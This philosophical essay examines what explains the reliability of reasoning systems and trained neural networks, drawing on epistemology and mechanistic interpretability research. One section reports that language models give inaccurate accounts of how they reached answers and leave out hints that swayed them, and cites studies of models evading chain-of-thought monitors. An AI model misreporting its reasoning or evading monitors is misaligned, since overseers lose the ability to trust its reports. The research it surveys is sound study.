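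Schechter makes the same point with dice. Someone rolls many sets of five dice, each set a different colour, and keeps only the sets that come up all sixes. This rule explains why the collection contains only sixes. But each set in it, such as the faded blue one, came up all sixes by chance, with a probability of 1 in 7,776.

Suppose a firm tests 1,024 programs on ten yes-or-no questions and keeps only those that get full marks. This selection explains why all the firm's programs passed, but not why any particular program gives right answers. That program may be able to answer such questions, or it may have been lucky. If all 1,024 programs guess at random, on average one will get full marks, and it will get about five of the next ten questions right.

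A longer test makes guessing an implausible explanation, since a program that guesses has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of getting a hundred questions right. But if the right option is always listed first, a program that always picks the first option will score as well as one that works out the answers. The firm wanted a program that works out the answers, but it could not use its test to distinguish the two. Selection can therefore answer part of the etiological question, why the firm has programs that score well, without answering the operational question of how those programs work.

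Sober's claim is much more contentious when applied to organisms. As Helgeson (2015) states it in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, the claim is that selection does not explain why a particular animal has a trait rather than lacking it. Sober's reason is that if selection had gone differently enough to remove the trait, that animal would never have existed. Helgeson argues that neither side can make its case without saying what would count as the same animal.

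In *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, Birch (2012) argues against a different assumption, that something explains an outcome only if changing it would have changed the outcome. He imagines a traveller in London who can't get to Paris because there are leaves on the line in London and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Both problems help explain why the traveller is stuck, even though fixing only one of them would not have got him to Paris. Similarly, selection might help explain an animal's traits even if changing the selection alone would not have given that animal different traits.

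Most of this dispute does not apply to the firm's programs. They existed before the test, and the test did not alter them, so a program that passed would have given the same answers if the firm had kept every program. The case is less clear if the firm copies the programs that passed, makes small changes, and tests again, because the later programs exist because of the earlier tests. Training a neural network raises the problem in another form, since it repeatedly alters one system.

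Schechter thinks evolution only needs to explain why most people reason reliably, because that is the striking fact. Among a vast number of creatures with random rules, a few would be reliable by chance, and nobody would find those few mysterious. But he admits in *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?* that it is hard to be satisfied with "I was lucky" as an account of one's own reliability. A hospital that has bought a single program is in a similar position. Whether the program's test score is remarkable depends partly on how many other programs the maker tried and discarded, which the hospital may never learn.

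### Arguments that explain without persuading

In the operational answer for deduction, we show that "from both *p* and *q*, infer *q*" preserves truth by supposing that "both *p* and *q*" is true, noting that *p* is then true and *q* is true, and concluding that *q* is true. This is awkward because the last step uses the rule it is meant to support.

The philosopher Susan Haack made this objection in 1976. According to *Haack, Dummett, and the Justification of Deduction*, she compared it to David Hume's problem about induction, the practice of inferring from observed cases to new ones. Induction's past success supports relying on it tomorrow only if one already trusts induction. Likewise, the proof would not persuade someone who doubted the rule about "both".

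Michael Dummett's lecture "The Justification of Deduction" (1973) offers a solution by distinguishing arguments meant to persuade from arguments meant to explain. To persuade someone, an argument must start from premises they accept and reach a conclusion they don't yet accept. In an explanation, everyone already accepts the conclusion, and it may even be their reason for believing the premises. In Aristotle's example, the planets shine steadily because they are near, and their steady light is also the evidence that they are near.

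So the proof about "both" can explain why the rule works to people who already accept that it does, as most people do, but it is no use against a sceptic about logic.

However, bad rules can also have circular arguments in their favor. Consider the rule "from *if p then q* and *q*, infer *p*". It is a bad rule because even if rain always makes the street wet, a wet street may only mean that someone has washed it. A person who used this rule could still defend it by arguing that if the rule preserves truth, then two and two make four; two and two do make four; so the rule preserves truth. The rule permits this argument, but the argument explains nothing, because its conclusion is false. An argument can explain why its conclusion is true only if the conclusion is true, and the argument cannot also be the evidence for that.

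Dummett wanted more than a proof for each rule. According to *To Explain Deduction* (2017), the deepest task he set was to explain how deduction can be both legitimate and useful. These seem to conflict, because an inference is safe if the premises already contain the conclusion, but then it is unclear how anyone could learn from it. Dummett hoped that a theory of meaning would resolve this, but *The Justification of Deduction* (2001), a later article with the same title as his lecture, argues that his theory does not. Schechter's more modest answer is that deduction turns information people already have into a form they can use.

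### Whether to doubt reliability that nobody can explain

Field and Schechter worry about cases where we have good reason to think that no explanation of a system's reliability exists. They do not claim that anyone who merely lacks an explanation should stop relying on the system, since people relied on their eyes for thousands of years without knowing how vision works, and they were right to.

Field describes a person who claims to have mostly true beliefs about what happens each day in a remote village in Nepal. We should be very suspicious of this claim if we have good reason to doubt that any mechanism could keep the person informed. Schechter adds that we should also be suspicious if we have good reason to doubt that anything could explain how the person came to have such a mechanism.

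Being unable to explain why people's beliefs about a subject are reliable doesn't show that those beliefs are false. Schechter describes the result as a tension among several views. Suppose an apparently fair coin is flipped a thousand times and comes up heads on every prime-numbered flip and tails on all the others. A sensible observer would doubt that the coin is fair, not that it landed as it did. Likewise, someone who can't explain why people are reliable about logic might give up the claim that logic is objective, or some other background belief, before giving up logic. People may have to accept some tensions without resolving them.

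A passage in David Lewis's *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) provides a quick way to dismiss the whole worry. If something is a necessary truth, Lewis wrote, "believing that so-and-so is an infallible method of being right". Error is then impossible, and there is apparently nothing to explain.

By that reasoning, a display stuck at 408 is an infallible method of being right about 24 × 17. In a way it is, but this doesn't explain how it came to stick at the right number. Schechter gives the example of a person who reliably believes some very complicated mathematical truths but shows no other mathematical ability. Surely that reliability needs explaining. He argues that Lewis's point answers the operational question of how the system works but leaves open the etiological question of how it came to be reliable. Schechter later withdrew the attribution to Lewis, who had mentioned the idea only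 in an argument meant to reduce it to absurdity. Others have since defended more careful versions of the idea.

Baras argues that what we want, when a match is striking, is an explanation that makes it highly probable. Let *A* be the fact that people hold certain beliefs, *B* the fact that those beliefs are true, and *E* the explanation of why people hold them. If the beliefs are necessary truths, *B* has probability 1, so

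P(*A* and *B* | *E*) = P(*A* | *E*).

Anything that makes the beliefs probable therefore makes *true* beliefs equally probable. This does not hold for ordinary facts. Baras imagines believing, out of wishful thinking, that a yearbook will pick his article as one of the year's ten best. Wishful thinking makes the belief very likely, but the editors could easily have overlooked the article. On the subway example, he replies that even if each of the thousands of journeys has its own explanation, their combination is still very improbable, and that this is why the prime totals seem mysterious.

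Schechter answers that making something probable is not explaining it, and the falling barometer is a case in point.

Another case also counts against Baras. Suppose explorers find a cave where natural markings on the wall, read as digits, form a correct multiplication table for all two-digit numbers. Geologists then show that the minerals could hardly have settled in any other pattern. By Baras's standard they have explained why the table is right, but most people would still want to know why that pattern matches correct arithmetic. Baras could reply, as he does about a variant of the subway case, that a mystery may remain without giving anyone a reason to change their beliefs. This is true of the cave because the explorers can check the table by doing the multiplication, but nobody can check the whole of mathematics without using mathematics. This is also where Baras most strongly suspects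 that his argument begs the question, by assuming that the beliefs are true.

Clarke-Doane doubts that there is a clear problem left to solve. He asks what an explanation could add once we know that our beliefs are *safe*, meaning that we could not easily have had false ones, and *sensitive*, meaning that we would not have held them if they had been false. Necessary truths could not have been false, so beliefs in them are automatically sensitive. If evolution or upbringing made it hard for us to believe anything else, these beliefs are also safe. He proposes a principle called *Modal Security*, which Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019) apply to individual beliefs in a paper of the same name. Roughly, information that is not direct evidence that a belief is false can undermine the belief only by giving reason to doubt that it is safe or sensitive.

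Schechter offers a counterexample. Suppose you learn that people believe water is H₂O only because a secret society, founded in the 1200s, adopted this as a creed without evidence and has faked the experiments ever since. Philosophers generally hold that if water is H₂O, it could not have been anything else. The society is also so powerful that people could not easily have believed otherwise. The belief is therefore safe and sensitive, but you should surely lose confidence in it.

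That seems right, and it makes Modal Security hard to accept as it stands. Topey (2021) suggests one way to repair the challenge: ask what might be false for all anyone knows, rather than what could have been false. But the person who hears about the secret society has learned where the belief came from and that its source had nothing to do with water, which is much more than lacking an explanation.

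The same distinction applies to machines. If nobody knows how a program recognises pneumonia in X-rays, that is no reason to doubt that an explanation exists, since X-rays of pneumonia differ from others and the program receives the images. But if a program named the winning lottery numbers ten weeks in a row, someone could reasonably suspect that the record was faked or that the draw was not random, because the program's inputs should contain no information about which balls will drop.

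## Explaining the correctness of trained neural networks

If the program that recognises pneumonia is a trained neural network, its success presumably has an explanation, but its developers can't find it in a design, because nobody wrote a procedure for recognising pneumonia. Probably nobody wrote a specification either. The developers collected X-rays that doctors had labelled and used the labels as the standard of correctness.

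Training adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the units after it. A training program compares the network's output with the label, slightly changes the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. This partly answers the etiological question, since a process that keeps reducing errors is likely to produce a network that makes few. But many different procedures would match the same labels, and knowing how the training went is not enough to determine which one the network learned.

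Reading the weights doesn't help much either. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) give two reasons why such networks are *opaque*, meaning that even their makers cannot follow how they produce their outputs. One is that nobody can hold so many numbers in mind at once. The other, which Boge had argued in earlier work, is that the weights are adjustable parameters "devoid of content". An astronomer's model of the solar system has a number that stands for the mass of Jupiter from the start, whereas a weight stands for nothing until someone works out what it does. So explaining why a network is right requires reconstructing the interpretation and the procedure before proving anything about them.

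### Adding on a circle

Researchers have explained the correctness of a few very small trained networks. In the best-known case, Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). This is addition on a clock with hours numbered 0 to 112, so 60 + 70 gives 17 (130 − 113). The task has an exact standard of correctness, but the network received it only through examples, which covered 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

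The network, which was similar to those behind chatbots but much smaller, began by memorising. It soon got all its training examples right but did badly on other pairs. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the examples. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. The network got every training example right both before and after the improvement, so no one could have detected from its training accuracy that its procedure had changed.

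Nanda and colleagues then reverse-engineered the trained network and found that it converts numbers into angles, adds the angles, and reads the answer from their sum.

Each number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, and the first layer gives it a position on a circle. At a *frequency* of 14, for instance, each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn, so 60 is at 156.1° and 70 is at 242.1°, ignoring whole turns. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of the point on the circle.

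The middle layers add the angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

For 60 and 70, the first identity gives (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°. This is the correct angle, because 156.1° + 242.1° = 398.2°, which is one full turn plus 38.2°.

The last layer scores each possible answer *c* from 0 to 112 by the cosine of the angle between *c* and the sum. At this frequency 17 is at 38.2°, the same angle as the sum, so its score is 1, the highest a cosine can be. The network does the same at four other frequencies (35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the scores with some weighting, and outputs the answer with the highest total.

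### Why 17 gets the highest score

For any pair of numbers *a* and *b*, the score of an answer *c* at frequency *k* is

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

If *c* is the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113 (here, 130 − 17 = 113), so the angle is a whole number of turns and its cosine is 1. If *c* is wrong, *a* + *b* − *c* is not a multiple of 113. Multiplying it by *k* doesn't make it one, because 113 is prime and *k* is smaller than 113. The angle is then not a whole number of turns, and its cosine is less than 1. So the right answer always has the largest cosine, for all 12,769 pairs. The network needs no separate step to subtract 113, because going round the circle does that.

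By this argument, a single frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were exact. The extra frequencies protect the answer against the network's imprecision. At frequency 14 alone, the right answer, 17, would score 1 and the wrong answers 9 and 25 would score 0.998, so a tiny error in the network could put one of them ahead. With five frequencies of equal weight, 17 scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 1 and 33, score about 2.6.

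This is the same sort of normative explanation as the one for the calculator, and it supports the same sort of predictions. For example, we can predict from it that the network would be no use for ordinary addition, since 130 and 17 are at the same place on each of its circles.

### How closely the network follows the procedure

The proof covers an ideal procedure that the network only approximates. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. In the layer that does most of the trigonometry, 433 of the 512 units behave mostly like a simple combination of sines and cosines at a single frequency.

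A pattern can be present in a network without affecting its answers, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. Deleting the key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting everything else from the scores lowered the network's error measure by 70%. This is good evidence that the circles produce the answers and that the rest is mostly noise.

The explanation does not prove that the noise never changes an answer. That hardly matters here, because anyone can run all 12,769 pairs through the network to check. For a network with too many possible inputs to test, the remaining 5% would be a real gap in the explanation. Nanda and colleagues also say that their analysis took a lot of manual effort, and that larger models use more circuits to do harder tasks.

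Other networks don't all add this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that changing the training settings could produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task, but argues that these mechanisms are versions of one abstract algorithm. If so, one proof might cover many networks, just as the proof about repeated addition covers every calculator that multiplies that way, though each network would still need its own evidence that it runs the algorithm. The idea seems to extend to other types of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a network that receives and produces pictures of numbers, and finds that it also combines periodic features using trigonometric identities.

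### Proving how often a network is right

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to connect the ideal procedure to the actual weights. They trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. They aimed to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy from its weights.

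They first worked out how the networks do it. Each network gives every number in the list a share of its *attention*, a weighting that determines how much the number contributes to the output. The weighting grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, so 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as 38. The network then copies the number that gets the most attention. Copying is dependable only for numbers above about 6, and a network may therefore fail when all four numbers are smaller. Such lists are very rare, though, so most of the 0.08% of wrong answers must have some other cause.

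One can prove a network's accuracy without knowing any of this by running it on all 16.8 million possible lists and counting the correct answers. Gross and colleagues treat this as one extreme of a range of 102 proof strategies, and measure a proof's length by the amount of computation it requires.

| Strategy | What it uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about how the network works | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
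| "Cubic" proof | The separate paths through the network | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| "Sub-cubic" proof | The whole account of attention and copying | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one mathematical refinement | The same account | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof considers only lists with at most three different numbers. The network blends the numbers in a list in proportion to the attention it gives each one, so its output for 5, 12, 40, 20 lies roughly between its outputs for simpler lists such as 5, 5, 40, 20 and 12, 12, 40, 20. If it is right on all the simpler lists, it is also right on this one. Checking only the simpler lists cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

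The shorter proofs go further by treating many cases as one. For example, all sufficiently small numbers get little attention, so a proof can group them and assume the worst case for the whole group. More generally, when a proof doesn't explain some part of the network, it has to assume that part does as much harm as possible. The guaranteed accuracy therefore falls to 70.2%, although the networks are right 99.92% of the time. The lower figure reflects what can be proved with little computation, and is a poor measure of how good the networks are.

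Like the calculator's table of 8,100 products, the brute-force proof establishes exactly how often the network is right but doesn't explain why. The shorter proofs depended on understanding the network. When a network fitted the simplified account of its attention more closely, proofs of the same length generally gave a tighter guarantee. The tightness of a short proof is therefore some measure of how good an explanation is. This is useful because, as Schuster and Boge point out, there is usually no independent standard for judging whether an explanation of a network is correct. They suggest checking whether several methods of explanation agree, but add that the methods could agree and still be wrong.

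The main obstacle was that small errors added up in the proof. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues replaced three parts of the network with simple, close approximations. They didn't know how the three errors would combine, so they had to assume the worst combination. This made the bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing of interest. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real network. If they are right, it may not be possible to find short proofs for large networks, even when the networks work well.

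### Estimates that do not use samples

One way around this is to stop assuming the worst case. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, describes its research as an attempt to combine formal verification with the study of networks' internal workings. ARC looks for algorithms that take a network's weights and estimate how the network will behave on average. The estimate can be wrong, but it must be at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs for the same computing time.

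ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of estimate in terms close to Aristotle's. An estimate from structure, which ARC calls *mechanistic*, finds the reason for the average, whereas sampling can "merely infer the existence of a reason". Suppose a program takes 20 binary digits and outputs 0 or 1, and the only structural argument available suggests that it nearly always outputs 0. It is then run on 100 inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling now predicts 1 on the other million or so inputs. The mechanistic estimate includes the 100 observed outputs but remains 0 for the rest, giving an average of about 0.0001, because nothing known about the program connects the tested inputs with the untested ones.

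That answer is absurd as a guess about this program, but it shows how strictly ARC separates a reason to expect an output from a record of past outputs. ARC also holds that if the program always outputs 1, there is a short explanation why, and an estimator given that explanation would answer correctly.

Explanations are of practical interest because they could help estimate the chance of failures too rare to find by testing. In ARC's example, a disaster happens only if three things go wrong together, each with a chance of one in a million, and someone can see from the system's structure that the three are independent. The chance of disaster is then one in 10¹⁸. Testing the whole system would take about 10¹⁸ trials to find this out, but measuring the three parts separately would take only about three million. The weak point is the claim of independence, which rests on an understanding of the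 structure, so an error in that understanding could make the estimate wrong.

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks, whose weights are random. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of such networks without running them on any input. Their method describes the inputs by their averages, variances and more complicated statistics of the same kind, then calculates how each layer changes those statistics. They proved that the method is more efficient than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, for networks of a fixed depth and when high accuracy is required. The proof assumes that each unit applies a polynomial, which was not true of the networks in the experiments.

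In those experiments, the networks' layers were 256 units wide. For the same amount of computing, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as accurate as sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as accurate on networks with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. The method did best on rare events. Using as much computing as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within about 30%, whereas that many samples would usually include no such event.

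A random network has no task, so nothing about it is correct or incorrect. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, which has yet to be extended to trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, shows how far off that is. One of them has 432 weights and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. According to *AlgZoo*, even matching sampling with a mechanistic estimate on this network would be "a major research breakthrough".

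If someone found such an explanation, even for a large network, it would give a success rate based on an account of the network rather than a count of past cases, which is more than the shopkeeper has. People probably still wouldn't understand why the network is right, since ARC expects the explanation to be as long as the network and perhaps just as incomprehensible. An algorithm could use the explanation to answer questions about what would happen if things were different, but a person could only ask the algorithm.

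An estimate of this kind also needs a precise standard, which exists for board games and formal mathematics. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, ARC would use a second AI system that classifies outputs as catastrophic or not. The estimate would then be of the chance that this classifier labels an output catastrophic, and ARC accepts that a more capable system might fool the classifier.

### When a model describes its own method

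A language model may not accurately explain how it reached an answer when asked. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues that the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025, shows this problem. One of its cases is how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other handles only the last digits and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95.

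Combining an estimate of the sum with its exact last digit works because, if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, only one number in that range has the right last digit. For example, an estimate of 92 leaves the numbers from 88 to 96, and only 95 ends in 5. This explanation also predicts that if the estimate is too far off, the answer should still have the right last digit but be wrong by a multiple of ten.

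When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. That method is sound and gives the same answer, but it doesn't explain the model's answer because the model didn't use it. Similarly, the design of the calculator with two cancelling faults didn't explain what that calculator showed. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to learn its own method for doing the sums.

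The finding itself is a little less certain than the one about the circles. The method works on a simplified copy of the model, and Lindsey and colleagues say that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Many later models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the answer might depend on what they wrote. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that led the model to it.

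A model can use a hint without writing anything down, so these cases may be the least favourable ones. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) studied harder tasks in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, and found that models that needed written steps to do a task struggled to keep what they were doing out of those steps. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence when the model uses it to do the task than when it only describes what the model did. The model needed no written working to add 36 and 59, and it gave its explanation afterwards.

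### A proof from an unexplained author

Sometimes an output includes evidence that readers can check without trusting the author's account of the method. Suppose an AI company publishes several hundred mathematical manuscripts by one of its models, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the checker accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or how.

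A Lean proof establishes that an answer is right and may also explain why, though some proofs work through thousands of cases and give little insight. The proof does not explain why the model is good at finding proofs. A person could read every Lean proof, find them all convincing, and still have no idea whether the next manuscript will be correct. This matters for manuscripts without a Lean proof, where the reader has to either trust the author or check the argument by hand.

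The checked proofs are poor evidence of the model's reliability unless the company also reports how many attempts failed, because a model that produced a hundred bad proofs for every good one could supply the same collection.

The model and the checker together, however, form a system whose correctness is easy to explain. A calculator could find 24 × 17 by guessing a number at random, subtracting 17 from it 24 times, and displaying the number only if nothing is left over. It would never display a wrong product, and we can fully explain why without mentioning how it guesses. That explanation doesn't cover how long it takes to find an answer, which could be very long with random guesses. Similarly, the checker explains why no false theorem gets through, but not how the model manages to submit so many true ones.

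This arrangement works only under two conditions. Somebody has to translate the theorem into Lean correctly, because a proof of a slightly different statement is no help, and a computer can't check whether the translation matches what the mathematician meant. The standard also has to be one that a program can check, and no program could check whether Lucie's credit score is correct.

### What makes an output about something

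The central question of Cappelen and Dever's book is what makes a number like Lucie's score of 550 a statement about her credit at all. Lucie asks the bank what the number 13,483, produced by one unit in the middle of the network, means about her creditworthiness. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself, and that only the network as a whole assesses her. Lucie wonders how numbers that mean nothing can combine to produce one that does.

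Even for arithmetic, a network's weights don't determine which operation it is for. Suppose a network adds modulo 4, using the symbols 0, 1, 2 and 3. If we relabel these as 1, 2, 4 and 3, in that order, the same network multiplies modulo 5. For example, 2 + 3 = 1 becomes 4 × 3 = 2, which is correct because 12 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Every correct sum becomes a correct product. Someone who had only the network's weights, without the labels, could not tell whether it was meant to add or multiply.

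Cappelen and Dever defend a form of *externalism*, the view that what a word or an output is about depends partly on things outside the speaker or the machine. Kripke made a similar view about names famous. People today can talk about Aristotle, even if much of what they believe about him is false, because their use of the name goes back through a chain of other speakers to the man himself. The starting thought about the bank's program is that its outputs concern credit risk because of the history that produced them. The bank tells Lucie that the same initial program, trained on different examples, could have ended up judging people's politics or their favourite films.

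This explains how 550 can mean something although 13,483 apparently doesn't. It also gives training a new relevance, because training helps determine what the output means as well as causing its accuracy. But the training history may not determine a single meaning. The training examples came from human assessors who were trying to judge whether people would repay, so the score could be about the risk that Lucie will not repay, or about what an assessor would have said of her. If the assessors were prejudiced against people from her street, 550 could be wrong on the first reading and correct on the second.

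The two readings require different explanations. On the second, an explanation only has to show how the network copies the assessors. On the first, it also has to show why the assessors are right, as with the device that copied a distant calculator. The bank uses the score to decide whom to lend to, which suggests the first reading.

### Ratings in place of a specification

Whether Lucie repays will eventually be known, so her score can at least be checked against the outcome. Many of the tasks people give to language models have no such outcome. Developers often train a model by asking people which of two answers is better, then adjusting the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. There is no written standard for what makes a summary good or advice sensible, and the raters often disagree.

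One could treat the ratings as the standard of correctness. A normative explanation would then show why raters prefer the model's answers. This is the right explanation for a few tasks. If a company wants a slogan that people like, people's preferences determine whether a slogan is right, much as the central bank's announcement determines the official exchange rate. But it is clearly the wrong explanation for medical advice, because raters can prefer a confident answer to a correct one. Even a flawless explanation of their preferences could leave open whether the advice is good.

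Specifying part of the standard is usually more promising. Nobody can define a good summary of a contract, but everyone would agree that each sum of money in the summary must also appear in the contract. If someone could show that a model produces amounts only by copying them from the contract, that would explain why its summaries meet this condition. Other conditions could follow, each with its own explanation. The list would never be a full specification, so a summary could satisfy every condition without being good.

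Even when people disagree about the standard itself, an explanation can show why an output is right if a certain standard applies. Lucie's bank might show that her score follows from a rule that weighs missed payments heavily. She could accept this but object to the rule, because her missed payments date from a month in hospital. She and the bank can't have that argument about the current network, because nobody can say what rule, if any, it follows.

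## Whether tested reliability is enough without an explanation

Lucie's bank can't say what rule its network follows, but it may be able to show that the network predicts missed payments well. Most people who use a calculator or a blood test likewise know that it is usually right but not why. Under reliabilism, the theory that ties justified belief to reliable processes, they can still be justified in believing the next result. In the best-known version, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman published in 1979, the believer doesn't have to know why the process is reliable, or even that it is.

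Reliabilism is attractive partly because it covers people who can't give reasons. A two-year-old who sees a dog is surely justified in believing a dog is there, though she has no views about eyesight. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, apply the theory to machine learning using an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. An expert and a novice see a bird land on a branch, and both believe it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. Both are right, but only the expert is justified, because the novice is guessing. The expert can't describe exactly how she recognises the bird, and nobody can describe exactly how a network trained on millions of bird pictures recognises it. Smart and colleagues think that people who accept the outputs of opaque networks are already reliabilists in practice.

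But the expert presumably also knows that she is reliable, because she has checked her identifications against field guides for years. To find out what reliability is worth by itself, philosophers have imagined people who are reliable but don't know it.

### Norman and Mr Truetemp

Laurence BonJour described the best-known of these people, Norman, in 1980. Norman's clairvoyance is completely reliable on certain subjects, but he has no evidence about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York.

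BonJour argues that the belief is irrational from Norman's own point of view. If Norman thinks he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to think so. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell the belief has no source, and he should drop it.

Keith Lehrer's 1990 example of Mr Truetemp is closer to the case of a person using a machine. A surgeon has put a device in Truetemp's head without telling him. It measures the temperature through a sensor on his scalp and makes him think of the right figure. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he never checks a thermometer. When he correctly thinks it is 104 °F, Lehrer says he does not know this, because he has no idea whether his thoughts about the temperature are reliable.

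Goldman replied to BonJour in 1986 that Norman ought to be suspicious, because if he had such a power, he would probably have noticed some sign of it by now. This gives the verdict most people want, that Norman is not justified, but only by requiring him to reflect on where his belief came from, which reliabilism had seemed to make unnecessary. A reliabilist could instead insist that Norman is justified and that the case is too strange for anyone's reaction to count for much. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg reported some evidence for this in 2008. People were less willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature after reading about a clear case of knowledge, and more willing after reading about a clear case of ignorance.

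BonJour argues that Norman lacks *justification*, and Lehrer argues that Truetemp lacks *knowledge*, which takes more than a true belief. Norman and Truetemp also lack *understanding*, since neither could say what makes his belief right or what would make it wrong. But neither has tested his beliefs. Suppose Truetemp buys a thermometer, writes down his next 300 thoughts about the temperature and finds that they all match its readings. Later the surgeon confesses and shows him how the device works.

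| Truetemp's situation | Is he justified? | Does he know the temperature? | Does he understand why he is right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has never checked | Disputed | Lehrer says no | No |
| He has checked 300 times | Yes | Yes | No |
| He has also learned how the device works | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A sceptic could dispute every "yes" in the table, but few other people would deny that the notebook helps. The shopkeeper with 300 correct sums is in the middle row. So the Norman and Truetemp cases give us a reason to want evidence of reliability, which a test record supplies. They don't yet give us a reason to want an explanation.

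### A better record and less knowledge

A judge can still have a good test record without examining what is being judged. Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, imagines a factory where one widget in every thousand is defective. Smith and Jones each have a detector and must mark widgets as sound or defective. Smith plays video games and stamps every widget "OK". Jones tests each widget carefully, but human error and random disturbances make her wrong three times in a thousand. Smith is wrong only once in a thousand, so he is the more reliable judge.

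If Jones errs equally often on sound and defective widgets, she will reject about four in every thousand, of which only one is defective. So when Smith and Jones disagree, Smith is right about three times in four. He could even make money by betting on the widgets they disagree about, and Adler has him offer the manager those bets.

Yet Adler thinks that Jones can know that a widget is sound and Smith can't. Smith would stamp the widget in front of him even if it were defective. He is like someone with one ticket in a huge lottery, who can be almost certain of losing but doesn't know it until the draw.

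Adler takes the example to show that justification and knowledge can't consist of a high proportion of true beliefs. The overall proportion does hide a difference between Smith, who is right about every sound widget and no defective one, and Jones, who is right about 99.7% of each. A doctor who told every patient that they did not have a certain rare disease would have a record like Smith's. But testers can discover this difference by reporting the two rates separately, without examining a system's inner workings.

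Adler also says that Smith understands the quality of the widgets less well than Jones does, and that a reliabilist can't easily repair the theory by counting this as part of his method. That seems right, but Jones's advantage is that her verdict depends on the widget, not that she understands the detector. She could be quite ignorant of how it works, and even the managers have failed to trace its errors. Knowledge may well require this kind of dependence, but the person who knows doesn't have to be able to explain it.

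### Testing a gauge against itself

If evidence of reliability is what matters, one has to ask where it may come from. In a paper of 2000, Jonathan Vogel imagined Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. The gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it. One day she decides to find out how good it is:

1. She looks at the gauge and sees that it reads "full".
2. She believes, because of the gauge, that the tank is full.
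3. She concludes that on this occasion the gauge was right.
4. She repeats this at many different levels of fuel, with the same result each time.
5. She infers that the gauge is reliable.

This procedure, called *bootstrapping*, is obviously worthless, yet every step looks acceptable. Eyesight is a reliable way to learn what a gauge reads, a reliable gauge is a reliable way to learn the fuel level, and inferring a general rule from many varied cases is often reliable too. If reliable processes are enough for justification, as reliabilism holds, it is hard to say where Roxanne goes wrong.

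The problem seems to be that her test could not have had any other outcome. A gauge stuck at "full" would also have passed. Similarly, the calculator stuck at 408 would get a perfect score on any test that used its own display as the answer key.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem arises for any theory, not just reliabilism, that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know the source is reliable. On such a theory, someone could use their own colour vision to conclude that it is reliable, by looking at a series of slides and noting each time that the slide looked red and was red. But a theory that required people to establish a source's reliability first would leave them unable to start, because they would need their senses to check their senses.

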